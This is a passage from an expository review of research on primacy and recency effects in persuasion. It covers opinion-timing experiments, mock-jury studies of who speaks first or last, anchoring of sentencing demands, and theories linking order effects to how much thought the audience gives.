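The calculation gets the sizes of the effects badly wrong, however. It makes the primacy in condition 2 less than a tenth as large as the recency in condition 3, but in the vaporizer trial the primacy was about a quarter larger. Giving the first speech a bigger head start does not help much, because a first speech strong enough to produce a large primacy effect after a week would also win easily on the day, which did not happen. If the −2.11 is right, the first of two consecutive speeches must fade more slowly than the second, not just start stronger, perhaps because listeners go over the first side's version of events during the week. Alternatively, the −2.11 may overstate the true effect, which is a serious possibility with so few listeners.

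### Two retests

Chester Insko repeated the four timings in *Primacy versus Recency in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Arguments and Measures* (1964). Warner Wilson and Howard Miller (not Norman) did so again with 320 students in *Repetition, Order of Presentation, and Timing of Arguments and Measures as Determinants of Opinion Change* (1968). Here are the order effects from all three experiments, next to the values for equal speeches whose effects halve every week:

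| Condition | Fading by half each week | Miller and Campbell | Insko | Wilson and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interval, no delay | 0 | 0.06 | −0.60 | 17 |
| 2. Delay only | 0 | −2.11 | 0.39 | about 0 |
| 3. Interval only | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 16 |
| 4. Interval and delay | 0.25 | −0.11 | 0.43 | 2 |

(Wilson and Miller's scores are plainly on a larger scale than the others, so only signs and rankings are comparable across the columns.)

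Insko's results are close to what fading alone predicts. All five predictions hold, although condition 4 exceeds condition 2 by only 0.04. Scaled to best fit Insko's scores, the halving values for conditions 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 1.32 and 0.66, compared with observed scores of −0.60, 0.39, 1.44 and 0.43. Fading alone predicts zero in conditions 1 and 2, so their departures from zero suggest noise of roughly half a point. The 0.43 in condition 4 is too small to rely on given that much noise.

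Insko did not find primacy after a delay. Adding a delay to back-to-back speeches moved opinion about one point towards the last speaker, whereas in the vaporizer trial it had moved opinion two points towards the first. The only hint of primacy in Insko's data is the −0.60 in condition 1, where Miller and Campbell had found no order effect.

Wilson and Miller's results fit neither of the earlier experiments very well. The interval between the speeches made almost no difference, as the last side gained 17 points without it and 16 with it. The delay reduced these gains to about 0 and 2 points, respectively. Three of the five predictions hold, and the two that fail both involve the large recency effect in condition 1.

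The fading theory can match the four scores if the forgetting curve is very steep. If a speech loses nearly all that it is going to lose before the opponent has finished speaking, a further week between the speeches adds nothing, and conditions 1 and 3 will look the same. After a delay both speeches will have faded equally, so conditions 2 and 4 will both be near zero. But this requires much faster fading than the Ebbinghaus-type curve above, on which condition 1 has only a fifth of the recency of condition 3. It seems at least as likely that the students were influenced by whatever they had just heard, for reasons that have little to do with how much of the first side they had forgotten.

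Miller and Campbell's own scores match four of the five predictions, bringing the total for the three experiments to twelve of fifteen. Chance alone would produce about seven or eight, but the comparisons overlap, so the count overstates the evidence. One of the three failures is a 0.17-point difference between conditions 1 and 4 in the vaporizer trial, which is too small to mean anything.

In all three experiments, the last side gained when there was an interval between the messages and the audience judged immediately. A delay before judging removed most of that gain, leaving none in the vaporizer trial, about 30% in Insko's experiment and about 13% in Wilson and Miller's. For a one-week delay, a curve that halves every week predicts that 50% of the gain would remain, and the Ebbinghaus-type curve predicts about 7%. The results suggest that the last speaker's advantage disappears quickly,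 and they favour a curve that drops fast and then flattens.

The evidence for primacy after a delay is much weaker. Miller and Campbell found a large effect, Insko found a small one in the opposite direction, and Wilson and Miller found none.

### Did people forget what had persuaded them?

The theory also attributes the fading of opinion to forgetting, which these opinion scores do not test. If so, order should affect retention much as it affects opinion, and people who remember more of one side should favour that side.

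Miller and Campbell tested memory as well as opinion. The group averages support the theory in one respect: according to LibreTexts, when the presentations were a week apart, people remembered much more about the side they heard last. In condition 3, this went along with recency in opinion. In condition 4, however, the opinion score was −0.11, so remembering more about the second side did not make people favor it. LibreTexts uses memory to explain the recency effect but does not explain the primacy effect in condition 2.

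The data on individual listeners provide weaker support. The correlation between retention and opinion was .28, so variation in memory was associated with about 8% of the variation in opinion (.28 squared).

The correlation of .28 is weaker evidence against the forgetting explanation than it looks. A short memory test and a short opinion scale both contain a lot of measurement error, which lowers any correlation between them. If each had a reliability of .7, an invented but ordinary value, two perfectly related quantities would show a correlation of only .7, and the observed .28 would correspond to a true correlation of about .4. People also arrive with different views about lawsuits and manufacturers, and these differences would weaken the correlation across individuals even if forgetting drove the change in every one of them.

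Still, a true correlation of .4 is far lower than one would expect if opinion were just the sum of the arguments people still remember. Listeners may well form an opinion during a speech and keep it after forgetting the reasons. In that case, what they recall on a memory test a week later no longer affects their opinion.

Miller and Campbell found that retention did not account for the change in opinion, according to Johnson (1970) in *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors*. They agreed with Hovland that the explanation might lie in how readily listeners accept an argument.

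Johnson's experiment, for a master's thesis at the University of North Dakota, tried to separate recall of arguments from acceptance of them. Students rated their attitude toward the university's pass-fail grading system, read statements for and against it, and rated their attitude again either immediately or a week later. Johnson then measured how much they recalled and how far they accepted the arguments. The correlation with final attitude was .09 for recall and .46 for acceptance, so recall shared less than 1% of its variance with final attitude and acceptance shared about 21%.

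The figure for recall is further evidence against a forgetting theory of persuasion. The figure for acceptance is harder to interpret, because Johnson measured acceptance after the students had given their final attitude. Someone who has just said they favour pass-fail grading will naturally rate the arguments for it as sound, so part of the correlation would come from the students' stated attitudes influencing their ratings.

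Johnson's experiment also amounts to a retest of conditions 1 and 2. Johnson expected recency when students answered immediately and primacy when they answered after a week, but found neither.

### The textbook rule

Introductory textbooks have turned the vaporizer trial into a simple rule. Dalhousie University's *Attitudes and Persuasion* (2020), citing Miller and Campbell, teaches that the first argument has more influence if the messages come back to back. If there is a delay after the first message and before the audience has to decide, the last message tends to be more persuasive. A current Lumen Learning course contains nearly the same rule.

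The first half of the rule summarizes the evidence poorly. Including Johnson's, these experiments contain eight tests of back-to-back messages, four with an immediate judgment and four with a delayed one. Only Miller and Campbell's condition 2 produced a clear primacy effect. Insko's condition 1 leaned slightly toward primacy, five others were at or near zero, and Wilson and Miller's condition 1 gave one of the two largest recency scores in their experiment. Even on Miller and Campbell's results alone, the rule is wrong for an audience that judges immediately, since their score there was 0.06.

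The second half of the rule is ambiguous because "after the first message and before the decision" covers both the interval between the messages and the delay before the decision, which Miller and Campbell set out to separate. The phrase therefore includes Condition 2, where a week passes between the first message and the decision. A reader who applied the rule to a candidates' debate held a week before an election would conclude that the last speaker has the advantage, but Condition 2 is the one condition in which Miller and Campbell found that the first speaker did.

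The second half of the claim is more accurate if "delay" means the interval between the messages, but it is still incomplete. All three experiments found recency when people made their judgments immediately after the later message, but none found much recency when there was a further delay before the judgment.

LibreTexts is more careful. It reports no order effect when people heard both sides and judged immediately. It advises speaking first if the opponent follows immediately and the audience will respond later, and speaking last if time separates the presentations and the audience will respond right after the second. This matches the 1959 results, but the advice to speak first rests on the primacy effect of −2.11, which three later tests failed to reproduce. The advice to speak last has much better support.

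*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reviews experiments on persuasion and other tasks and concludes that recency generally appears when people respond soon after the last message, and changes to primacy if the delay is long enough. The three timing experiments only partly support the first claim, since immediate judgments gave recency in four of six cases, counting conditions with and without an interval between the messages. They support the change to primacy even less.

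## Mock-jury experiments on who speaks first and last

Advocates can't choose who speaks last at trial, and the rules differ between countries. In a US federal criminal trial, under Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the prosecution closes first, the defence answers, and the prosecution may then speak again in rebuttal. German law gives the defendant the last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, explain that if a German prosecutor responds to the defence lawyer's closing speech, the lawyer may speak again but the prosecutor may not.

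Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*, sets out the usual American justification for the rule, which is that the side with the burden of proof should get the last chance to meet it, especially when the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Defenders of the rule add that a defendant can appeal if the prosecutor misbehaves in the final speech, whereas the prosecution has no remedy if the defence does. Mitchell is unconvinced, because American procedure otherwise gives the formal advantages to the defendant, even when that lets guilty people go free. Minnesota gave every defendant the last argument until an amendment gave prosecutors a rebuttal. When Mitchell wrote, Florida still gave the last argument to defendants who offered no testimony but their own.

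Whether the American order harms defendants depends on whether jurors show primacy or recency. Recency would make the rebuttal valuable to the prosecution, whereas under primacy the rebuttal may be fairly harmless and the prosecution would benefit from opening the trial instead.

According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, Lawson predicted "with a reasonably high degree of confidence" in a 1968 review that primacy influences jurors, and was especially concerned that prosecutors spoke both first and last. Lawson was mostly applying general research on persuasion to the courtroom. Experiments that tested this prediction with criminal cases have found primacy, recency or neither, partly because they varied quite different things.

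### Swapping the two cases

The cleanest design gives some mock jurors the prosecution's whole case first and others the defence's. V. A. Stone used a version of it in 1969 and found a clear primacy effect. According to Engel and colleagues, one group read the prosecution's case, marked a tentative verdict, read the defence's case, marked another, and then received a forceful final speech from the prosecution. The other group followed the same procedure but read the defence's case first.

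Stone's result is the best support for Lawson's prediction, but primacy is not the only possible explanation. Both groups heard the same prosecution speech last. For the group that began with the prosecution, that speech came straight after the defence's case and worked as a rebuttal. For the other group, it came straight after the prosecution's own case and may have added little. The speech may therefore have helped the prosecution more when it went first. The tentative verdicts are a further complication, because jurors had to take a position after hearing only one side.

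Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) also varied which side came first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. They found significant recency in three of their four conditions, and Thibaut and Walker went on to claim that recency was pervasive in criminal proceedings. Furnham (1986) also found recency, repeating a result Norman Anderson obtained in 1959 by having people judge the evidence as it came in.

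Chester Insko's 1962 experiment compared one-sided statements, which contained only favourable evidence, with two-sided statements, which also raised and dismissed the opponent's evidence. Insko found recency when a one-sided statement came before a two-sided one, and no order effect with the other combinations. When he told jurors at the outset that the facts were in dispute, a two-sided statement followed by a one-sided one produced primacy.

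The side that had dealt with its opponent's evidence won in both cases, although the results look opposite. Lumsdaine and Janis had found something similar with their talk on Russian atomic bombs. This also suggests that the reply advantage in a real trial comes partly from the second speaker knowing which evidence needs an answer.

In 1964, Insko suggested that the results conflicted because people who see the witnesses show recency and people who read the case show primacy, which would explain why Stone's readers showed primacy. A review in the Swiss periodical Crimiscope disputes this, citing two studies with written material that found recency, Weld and Roff's in 1938 and Costabile and Klein's in 2005. Engel and colleagues' participants also read the case and showed recency.

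### The case of the missing 5,200 euros

Engel and colleagues adapted a case that the psychologist Dan Simon and others had used. A building firm accuses an employee, Hans H., of stealing 5,200 euros from its safe. The safe's timer shows that someone last opened it at 19:14, and Hans is one of eight people with access to the safe. A technician is "at least 99%" certain that he saw Hans hurry out of the accounts office at about 19:15. In Hans's favour, a manager saw him at a school event across town at 20:00, wearing smart clothes he had not worn at work, and the drive takes 45 to 50 minutes at that time of day. Other evidence is weaker, such as a conviction at 18 for trying to break into an apartment.

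Participants read the evidence on a screen, one item at a time, and could not go back. Most items came with a sentence from the prosecution or the defence about what they showed. The instructions on reasonable doubt followed those that US federal courts in the Ninth Circuit give to juries.

The first study had 221 participants. One group saw the five incriminating items first and then the three exonerating ones, while the other saw the two kinds mixed together. Temple Law quotes conviction rates from the version published in 2020 of 32% when the exonerating evidence came last and 40% when the order was mixed. The regression coefficients in the 2017 preprint imply the same rates.

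That gap of 8 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The participants' estimates of the probability that Hans was guilty are better evidence. By the same coefficients, these averaged about 54% with the exonerating evidence last and 64% in the mixed order, a significant difference (p = 0.01). The comparison is still an odd test of having the last word, because both orders ended with an exonerating item and differed in how much of the defence's evidence came late.

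The second study, with 332 participants, fixed this by adding a group that saw the exonerating evidence first and the incriminating evidence last. In both studies, about half the participants also had to say halfway through which verdict they leaned towards. The table gives the second study's results, with conviction rates calculated from the preprint's coefficients.

| Order of the evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted, if not asked halfway | Convicted, if asked halfway |
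|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 28% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 41% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 55% | 58% |

Across all participants, about 30% convicted when the prosecution's evidence came first and about 56% when it came last, a large recency effect of 26 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 39 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not.

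The effect on the estimated probability of guilt was only about half as large, at roughly 13 points. Verdicts can move more than beliefs because a verdict is a yes or a no, so if many jurors are close to the point at which they would convict, a modest change in belief changes a lot of verdicts. The 13 points are in line with the 8 to 21 points that Wojciechowski and colleagues found among lawyers and lay people in Poland. They also cite a 2002 study by McKenzie and others with a smaller effect. Jurors in that study rated guilt at 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale after a strong prosecution case followed by a weak defence, and at 0.75 after the reverse order.

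Engel and colleagues thought the search for a coherent story might explain the order effect. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had argued that jurors build a story out of the evidence and pick the verdict that fits it. In doing so, people tend to give more weight to evidence that suits their verdict and less to the rest. To measure this, Engel and colleagues had participants rate each kind of evidence twice, once in an unrelated everyday setting (a colleague identifying the man who left flowers on a desk, for example) and once after the verdict. The ratings shifted towards the verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale, but the shift was about the same size in every order, so it does not explain why the evidence presented last had more influence.

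The paper concludes that a legal system should let the defendant speak last if the aim is to avoid false convictions. There are two problems with drawing this conclusion from these experiments.

The rules in dispute concern closing speeches, which come after the jury has heard all the evidence. Engel and colleagues instead changed the order of the evidence itself and let participants see it only once. They admit that a long trial might cancel out the order effects of closing arguments. A direct test of Rule 29.1 would hold the trial constant and let only some juries hear the prosecution's rebuttal.

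The choice of case is another problem. Engel and Glöckner had already published a calculation that the evidence in this version makes Hans guilty with a probability above 99.9%. By that standard, participants who acquitted were wrong, and hearing the defence last made the wrong answer more common. A defender of the German rule could reasonably reply that the same effect would protect an innocent defendant, and that legal systems rightly treat a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal. But the experiments include no innocent defendant, so they can't show how many false convictions the rule would prevent.

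### Stating a leaning halfway

The table shows no gain for the side that went first when participants were asked for a leaning. The order effect was 27 points for participants who were not asked and 25 points for those who were. In theory, asking should have helped the first side by creating the kind of commitment that Hovland and Mandell had suggested as a cause of Lund's primacy effect.

This finding is weaker than it may appear, because both figures have wide margins of error and the difference between them has a margin of about 26 points either way. If stating a leaning halved the recency effect or increased it by half, a study of this size might well miss the change. The data do rule out that stating a leaning turned recency into strong primacy.

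The participants also gave their leanings anonymously, on a screen that told them they could change their minds. Engel and colleagues' result is therefore what one would expect from Hovland, Campbell and Brock's experiment, in which only opinions written for publication protected the first message's influence against the second. The result is weak evidence about jurors who tell the rest of the jury that they think the defendant is guilty.

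It also makes the tentative verdicts a less convincing explanation of Stone's primacy effect, unless Stone's jurors thought of them as public. Asking for judgments more often may instead encourage recency. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found recency more consistently when people judged guilt after every item of evidence, and Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found it only then.

After seeing only incriminating evidence, 61% of participants leaned towards guilty, compared with 12% of those who had seen only exonerating evidence. By the end, the difference between the two groups had reversed. Engel and colleagues describe this as participants correcting for the one-sidedness of the evidence they saw first, and call it comforting news for criminal policy.

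This result does not seem reassuring. Both groups ended with the same evidence, so a proper correction would have left them about equally likely to convict. Instead, the group that had leaned towards guilty finished 25 points less likely to convict than the other. Perhaps people who notice that they have heard only one side discount it too heavily once they hear the other. That would resemble what happened when Luchins warned readers about first impressions and the second block of information then influenced them more than the first.

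### Opening statements

Some experiments that reviewers count as evidence for primacy kept the two cases in the same order. Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) tested when the defence should make its opening statement, which previews its case for the jury. They found that the defence won more acquittals by making the statement early than by waiting, and did best when it spoke before the prosecution's opening.

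This advantage of going early need not be a primacy effect between two equal messages. An opening statement gives jurors a way of interpreting the testimony that follows. If the defence waits until the prosecution has called its witnesses, jurors hear that testimony with only the prosecution's interpretation in mind. A side therefore benefits from offering its interpretation before the evidence, even if the evidence itself has more influence when it comes late.

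Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) varied how much each side's opening statement revealed. Brief statements promised little, while extensive ones previewed the evidence and how it would support that side's case. Engel and colleagues report that an extensive prosecution statement raised the number of guilty verdicts if the defence's statement was also extensive, and that an extensive defence statement lowered the number only if the prosecution's was brief.

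Put together, these mean that one combination stood apart from the other three:

| | Brief defence opening | Extensive defence opening |
|---|---|---|
| Brief prosecution opening | more guilty verdicts | fewer guilty verdicts |
| Extensive prosecution opening | more guilty verdicts | more guilty verdicts |

The defence gained only when it gave the jury the first full account. When the prosecution had already given one, a full reply from the defence did not help, and when neither side gave one, the prosecution did just as well. This fits a primacy effect for the first complete story, a more specific claim than Lawson's. It would also explain why Wells and colleagues found that the defence should speak early. But neither experiment shows what would happen if both sides gave full accounts and swapped speaking order. Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) also found that whether an explanation worked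 better before or after an ambiguous piece of evidence depended on how much the jurors liked to think.

### Single witnesses and single items

D. C. Pennington (not the Nancy Pennington of the story model) tested Thibaut and Walker's claim of pervasive recency. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982) argued that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure properly. The new experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of the testimony each one gave. Jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt came first and gave their strongest testimony first.

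Costabile and Klein (2005) found the reverse. Their mock jurors convicted more often when the last witness, rather than the first, presented a critical piece of incriminating evidence, whether or not it was admissible. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, this may be partly because jurors remembered the evidence better when it came late. In the vaporizer trial, memory was only weakly related to opinion, but jurors can hardly use decisive evidence they have completely forgotten.

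*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) also reports a recency effect, as Costabile and Klein did. Participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, presented in different orders, and convicted more often when the last piece was strong. In the first two studies, the fingerprints were strong evidence and the DNA was weak. In another, the researchers reversed these roles and found that the effect depended on the strength of the evidence, not its type. A final study used a different trial with six pieces of evidence to give a primacy effect a better chance of appearing, but again found only recency.

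These experiments concern the order of evidence within a trial, and most of them suggest putting the best witness last. Pennington's primacy effect is not a reason to prefer speaking before the other side, though reviews often cite it as one.

### When the last word did not help the defence

In German trials, the prosecution asks for a specific sentence, the defence then asks for a lower one, and the judge decides. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) argued in *The Last Word in Court* that this order puts the defence at a disadvantage, even though it speaks last, because the prosecution's number continues to influence the sentence.

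Psychologists call this anchoring. People's estimates move towards a number they have just considered, even if they know it is irrelevant. In the experiment, which Englich (2006) describes in *Blind or Biased?*, legal experts in the role of defence lawyer read about an alleged rape and a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison, then recommended a sentence. Those who had seen the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None said they had tried to move towards the prosecutor, and the strategies they reported included asking for the lowest possible sentence.

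The experimenters then showed judges and prosecutors, acting as the trial judge, each demand with a defence recommendation made in response to it. Their sentences rose and fell with the prosecutor's demand, mostly through its effect on the defence's recommendation. Experience in criminal law did not reduce the effect, although experienced participants were more confident in their decisions.

The disadvantage arose because hearing the prosecutor first led the defence lawyer to ask for the wrong number. This shows that hearing the opponent first can harm a speaker as well as help. The speaking order never changed, so the result is not a primacy or recency effect.

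Englich also reports experiments with Rost that did reverse the order. Judges gave lower sentences when the defence's demand came first. In a shoplifting case, the prosecutor's demand (three months or nine) influenced the sentence if it came first, but not if the defence had already asked for one month. These results imply a true primacy effect for sentencing demands. Englich suggested that defendants might do better if their lawyers went first, but conceded that judges would then presumably be biased by the defence's number.

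A larger experiment has not supported the idea. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a detailed file on a killing in a bar and asked them to pass sentence. The demands from the two sides came in three combinations, each in both orders:

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, prosecution second | Order effect |
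|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months | −1.5 |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months | −0.2 |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months | +1.1 |

Both demands strongly affected the sentence. Cutting the defence's demand from 75 months to 27 took about 18 months off the average sentence. Averaged over the three rows, the effect of speaking order was −0.2 months, with a margin of error of about 4.5 months either way, so any real effect is small beside sentences of seven or eight years.

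The students could turn back and look at the earlier demand, which would weaken any effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this by pointing out that German judges take notes and have both figures in front of them when they decide. That seems right for judges. Being able to look back may also partly explain why this experiment found no order effect, while Engel and colleagues, who let nobody look back, found a large one. American jurors listening to closing speeches may be somewhere between the conditions of the two experiments.

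Imhoff and Nickolaus present their result as evidence against the unfair advantage that Englich and colleagues described. It does count against the claim that judges give more weight to the first number, but the defence's demand in their experiment was fixed in advance, so it could not move towards the prosecutor's. Imhoff and Nickolaus think that professional lawyers are too experienced and well prepared for that to happen easily, whereas the 2005 experiment found that it did happen among legally trained people. The order may not matter to the judge, but the defence may still lose by going second if the prosecutor's demand influences its own. A defence lawyer who fixes the number before hearing the prosecutor's avoids this problem without any change to the rules.

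### From lone readers to real juries

D'Agostino and Seidmann (2017), in *The First and Last Word in Debates*, point out that mock trials remove the reply advantage by fixing the evidence. For a real litigant, that advantage includes choosing witnesses after seeing the opponent's. They cite the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška's view that any psychological advantage of going first is insignificant compared with the handicap of arguing before knowing how the other side's case will develop. If that is right, the experiments understate the value of speaking second, though the drift that Englich and colleagues found is a reason for some doubt.

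Participants in most of these experiments gave a verdict as soon as they had finished reading, which is when the earlier timing experiments found most of their recency effects. Real jurors may hear the first witness weeks before they vote, but they usually begin deliberating soon after the closing speeches, so the advantage of the last speech would have little time to fade.

The most obvious difference is that real jurors discuss the case with each other. D'Agostino and Seidmann conjecture that memory effects matter less when juries deliberate, because jurors can remind each other of what they have forgotten. They cite Arizona, which allowed jurors in civil trials to discuss the case before it was over. They argue that if memory were distorting verdicts, juries that talked during the trial should decide differently from juries that did not. Studies there found no significant differences.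 This evidence is indirect, because the speaking order in those trials was fixed and nobody could observe what verdicts the reverse order would have produced.

In a mock civil trial experiment described in an article on the legal website JD Supra, jurors who discussed the case before hearing all of the evidence gave more weight to the evidence that came after their discussion, as if everything before it had "already been covered". The reported effect on verdicts was 26.5 percent. Talking early seems to have produced a recency effect, though it might have been expected to refresh jurors' memory of the earlier evidence or commit them to it.

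Deliberation could also make an order effect larger. Suppose that each member of a twelve-person jury has the same chance of favouring conviction as Engel and colleagues' participants, and that the jury adopts the view that a majority of its members held at the start. With the prosecution's evidence first, 30% of jurors favour conviction, and only about 4% of juries begin with seven or more votes for it. With the prosecution's evidence last, 56% of jurors favour conviction, and about 56% of juries begin with such a majority. The 26-point gap between individuals becomes a gap of about 52 points between juries. Real juries don't always follow their initial majority, and a juror with a good memory may persuade the others. But discussion corrects errors best when people have made different ones, and all twelve jurors heard the case in the same order, so they may have made the same ones.

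## How much thought the audience gives: experiments since 1983

Stone's mock jurors and the German participants who judged Hans H. all read a prosecution case and a defence case, but Stone's readers favoured the side they read first and the Germans favoured the side they read last. Differences between the readers may partly explain this. According to one influential account, the order effect depends on *elaboration*, meaning how much thought a listener gives to the content of a message. People who think hard about the messages should end up closer to the first, while those who think little should end up closer to the second.

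### Why thinking might help the first speaker

Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman (2016), in *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*, explain the reasoning behind this claim. A person who thinks actively while listening forms an opinion during the first message, then looks for confirmation of it during the second and so discounts the opposing arguments. A person who is not thinking much forms no opinion until asked for one, and then relies on whatever is most recent and easiest to recall.

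A small model shows what this account requires. Suppose that the two messages are equally strong and the audience gives its judgment straight after the second. Let *p* be the share of the first message's push that still counts at that moment, and let *r* be the share of the second message's push that the listener argues away. The listener then leans towards the last speaker by

(1 − *r*) − *p*

which is negative, meaning primacy, whenever *p* + *r* is greater than 1. To take some invented values, a thoughtful listener with *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3 leans 0.2 towards the first speaker. A casual listener with *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0 leans 0.4 towards the last.

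Miller and Campbell's forgetting theory, without its assumption about interference, is the case where *r* is zero, which is why fading alone could never produce primacy. Resistance to the second message can produce it, but doesn't explain recency among casual listeners. If these listeners don't resist the second message and the first keeps its full force (*r* = 0 and *p* = 1), order makes no difference. For them to show recency when the messages come back to back, the first message must lose some of its force within minutes. The account could therefore be right about thoughtful people and wrong about casual ones, or the other way round.

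In two experiments reported in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) varied the order of two opposing messages and, separately, how much the topic mattered personally to the audience. Psychologists often create this difference in personal relevance by telling some students that their own university may adopt a new exam and others that a distant university may. Students who might have to sit the exam have a reason to examine the arguments.

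People with a personal stake showed primacy, and people without one showed recency. Since Haugtvedt and Wegener used both orders at each level of relevance, a stronger case on one side cannot explain the reversal. It is less certain that the amount of thought caused it, because a personal stake may also make people keener to defend an opinion once they have it, even if they think no harder than others.

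Haugtvedt and Wegener's account improves on Hovland and Mandell's guess that Lund's students were strongly motivated to learn the first argument. If it is right, the students could have thought just as much about the second argument, but mostly to find faults in it.

### People who enjoy thinking

An experimenter can also look for people who enjoy thinking, instead of giving some people a reason to think. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition* and usually measure it with an 18-statement questionnaire. People rate how well each statement, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", describes them.

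Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990), in *Juror interpretations of ambiguous evidence*, gave the need for cognition questionnaire to mock jurors. One side presented an ambiguous videotaped confession as support for its case, and the other side then argued that the confession supported the opposite conclusion. Jurors who scored high gave verdicts that fitted the first interpretation, while those who scored low relied more on the second. Qiu and Wang (2011) reported the same split among consumers who read positive and negative product reviews online.

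The confession experiment fits the elaboration account well, because early opinions have the most influence on how people interpret evidence when it is ambiguous. A juror who has settled on one reading of the tape can interpret every hesitation to suit it. Evidence such as a time-stamped lock record is harder to reinterpret, so the same jurors might show less primacy with it.

Mozuraitis and colleagues gave 32 students four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and did the same for genetic engineering in food. Each student read the case in favour first on one topic and the case against first on the other. On a seven-point scale, opinions moved about half a point further in a proposal's favour when the students read the supporting arguments second. This recency effect did not differ significantly with the students' need for cognition.

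With so few students, this is weak evidence against the earlier results. Each extra point of need for cognition reduced the recency effect by an estimated 0.10, with a margin of error of about ±0.41. A student one standard deviation above the average would show primacy only if the reduction exceeded about 0.44 per point, which is well above the estimate but just inside the margin of error.

Verbal ability mattered more than need for cognition. Mozuraitis and colleagues measured it with tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension. Students with low scores showed a recency effect of about one point on the seven-point scale, while students with high scores showed almost none. Need for cognition and verbal ability were moderately correlated (.39), so effects found in studies that measure only need for cognition may partly reflect verbal ability.

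This result supports half of the elaboration account, since weak readers went with whatever came last. Wegener and his colleagues also expect primacy from people who are motivated and able to process a message, according to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, but strong readers did not favour what came first. They seem to have combined the two sides, much as the Bayesian juror would.

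The students also wrote down what they remembered. Weaker readers, who showed a recency effect, recalled relatively more of the side they had read last. But neither the total amount students recalled nor the share from the later side significantly predicted how much order affected their opinions. As in the vaporizer trial, memory for the arguments explained little of the students' opinions.

Two dissertations on need for cognition also fail to show the reversal. Saad varied the order and strength of the prosecution's and defence's arguments in mock-jury experiments, the first of which had 224 participants judge a stabbing case. Jurors low in need for cognition were more prone to order effects, while those high in it followed the strength of the arguments. The results of Potter's *Need for cognition and the primacy effect* (2002) mostly did not support its predictions. An exploratory analysis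 found a hint that people high in need for cognition interpreted ambiguous behaviour in line with the first set of information, as Kassin's jurors had. This appeared only among participants who had no opportunity to think.

Saad's finding resembles Hovland's 1957 conclusion that order matters most to people with little desire to understand. On this view, thought makes people less susceptible to order effects in general, whereas Haugtvedt and Wegener claim that it pushes them towards the first speaker. If thought does reduce order effects in general, an advocate facing a careful audience has no reason to want to speak first.

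An experiment needs many more people to detect that thought weakens a recency effect than to detect that thought reverses it. Suppose half the audience listens casually and shows a recency effect of 5 percentage points. If the thoughtful half shows a primacy effect of 5 points, an experiment with about 3,200 people has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. If the thoughtful half shows no order effect, the experiment needs about 12,800 people for the same chance.

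### Hurry, tiredness and having to explain oneself

While some psychologists were finding that more thought produced primacy, others were finding primacy among people who thought less.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, argued that people often stop considering alternatives once they have reached a judgment. They called this "epistemic freezing". If so, anything that makes people want to finish quickly should increase primacy, and a fear of being wrong should reduce it. They ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, covering first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and the effect of an arbitrary number on later estimates. Early information had more influence under time pressure and less when participants expected their judgments to be evaluated.

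A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), reports three more experiments with the same result. In two of them, the researchers created the fear of error differently, by varying how much a mistaken judgment would harm the person being judged, so the original result is less likely to have depended on embarrassment alone.

The theory later grew into one about the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer to a question. According to *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), this need leads people to "seize" on early information to get an answer as soon as possible, and then "freeze" on that answer to keep it. The need varies from person to person, and circumstances can raise it.

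Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, compared students who had just sat a long final examination with students who were not tired. The tired students showed more primacy in their impressions of another person. This result is hard to reconcile with the elaboration account, which links primacy to more thought, because people are unlikely to think harder than usual just after a long exam.

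In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock had people read evidence from a criminal case and judge the defendant. Some read the evidence of guilt first, and others read the evidence of innocence first. Some learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment to another person, some learned this only after reading, and some never had to justify it. The early evidence had more influence than the later evidence on people who never had to justify their judgment and on those who learned afterwards, but people who knew beforehand showed no primacy effect. Both groups who had to justify their judgment knew this when they gave it, so the early warning probably changed how people took in the evidence rather than how cautiously they answered.

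Accountable people may think differently, and not just more. Someone who expects a stranger's questions has a reason to look for weaknesses in an early opinion, whereas someone with a personal stake may look for ways to defend it. If this plausible explanation is right, the amount of thought alone doesn't decide the order effect, and an experimenter would also have to know the purpose of the thinking to predict it.

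### Two labelled sides or one stream of arguments

In 2001, Richard Petty, Zakary Tormala, Chris Hawkins and Duane Wegener suggested another way to reconcile these results. They looked at whether the arguments were grouped, with the cases for and against under separate labels, or run together without labels. In two studies, participants read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy in different orders, either grouped or not. One study used the policy's personal relevance to vary how much people wanted to think, and the other used need for cognition.

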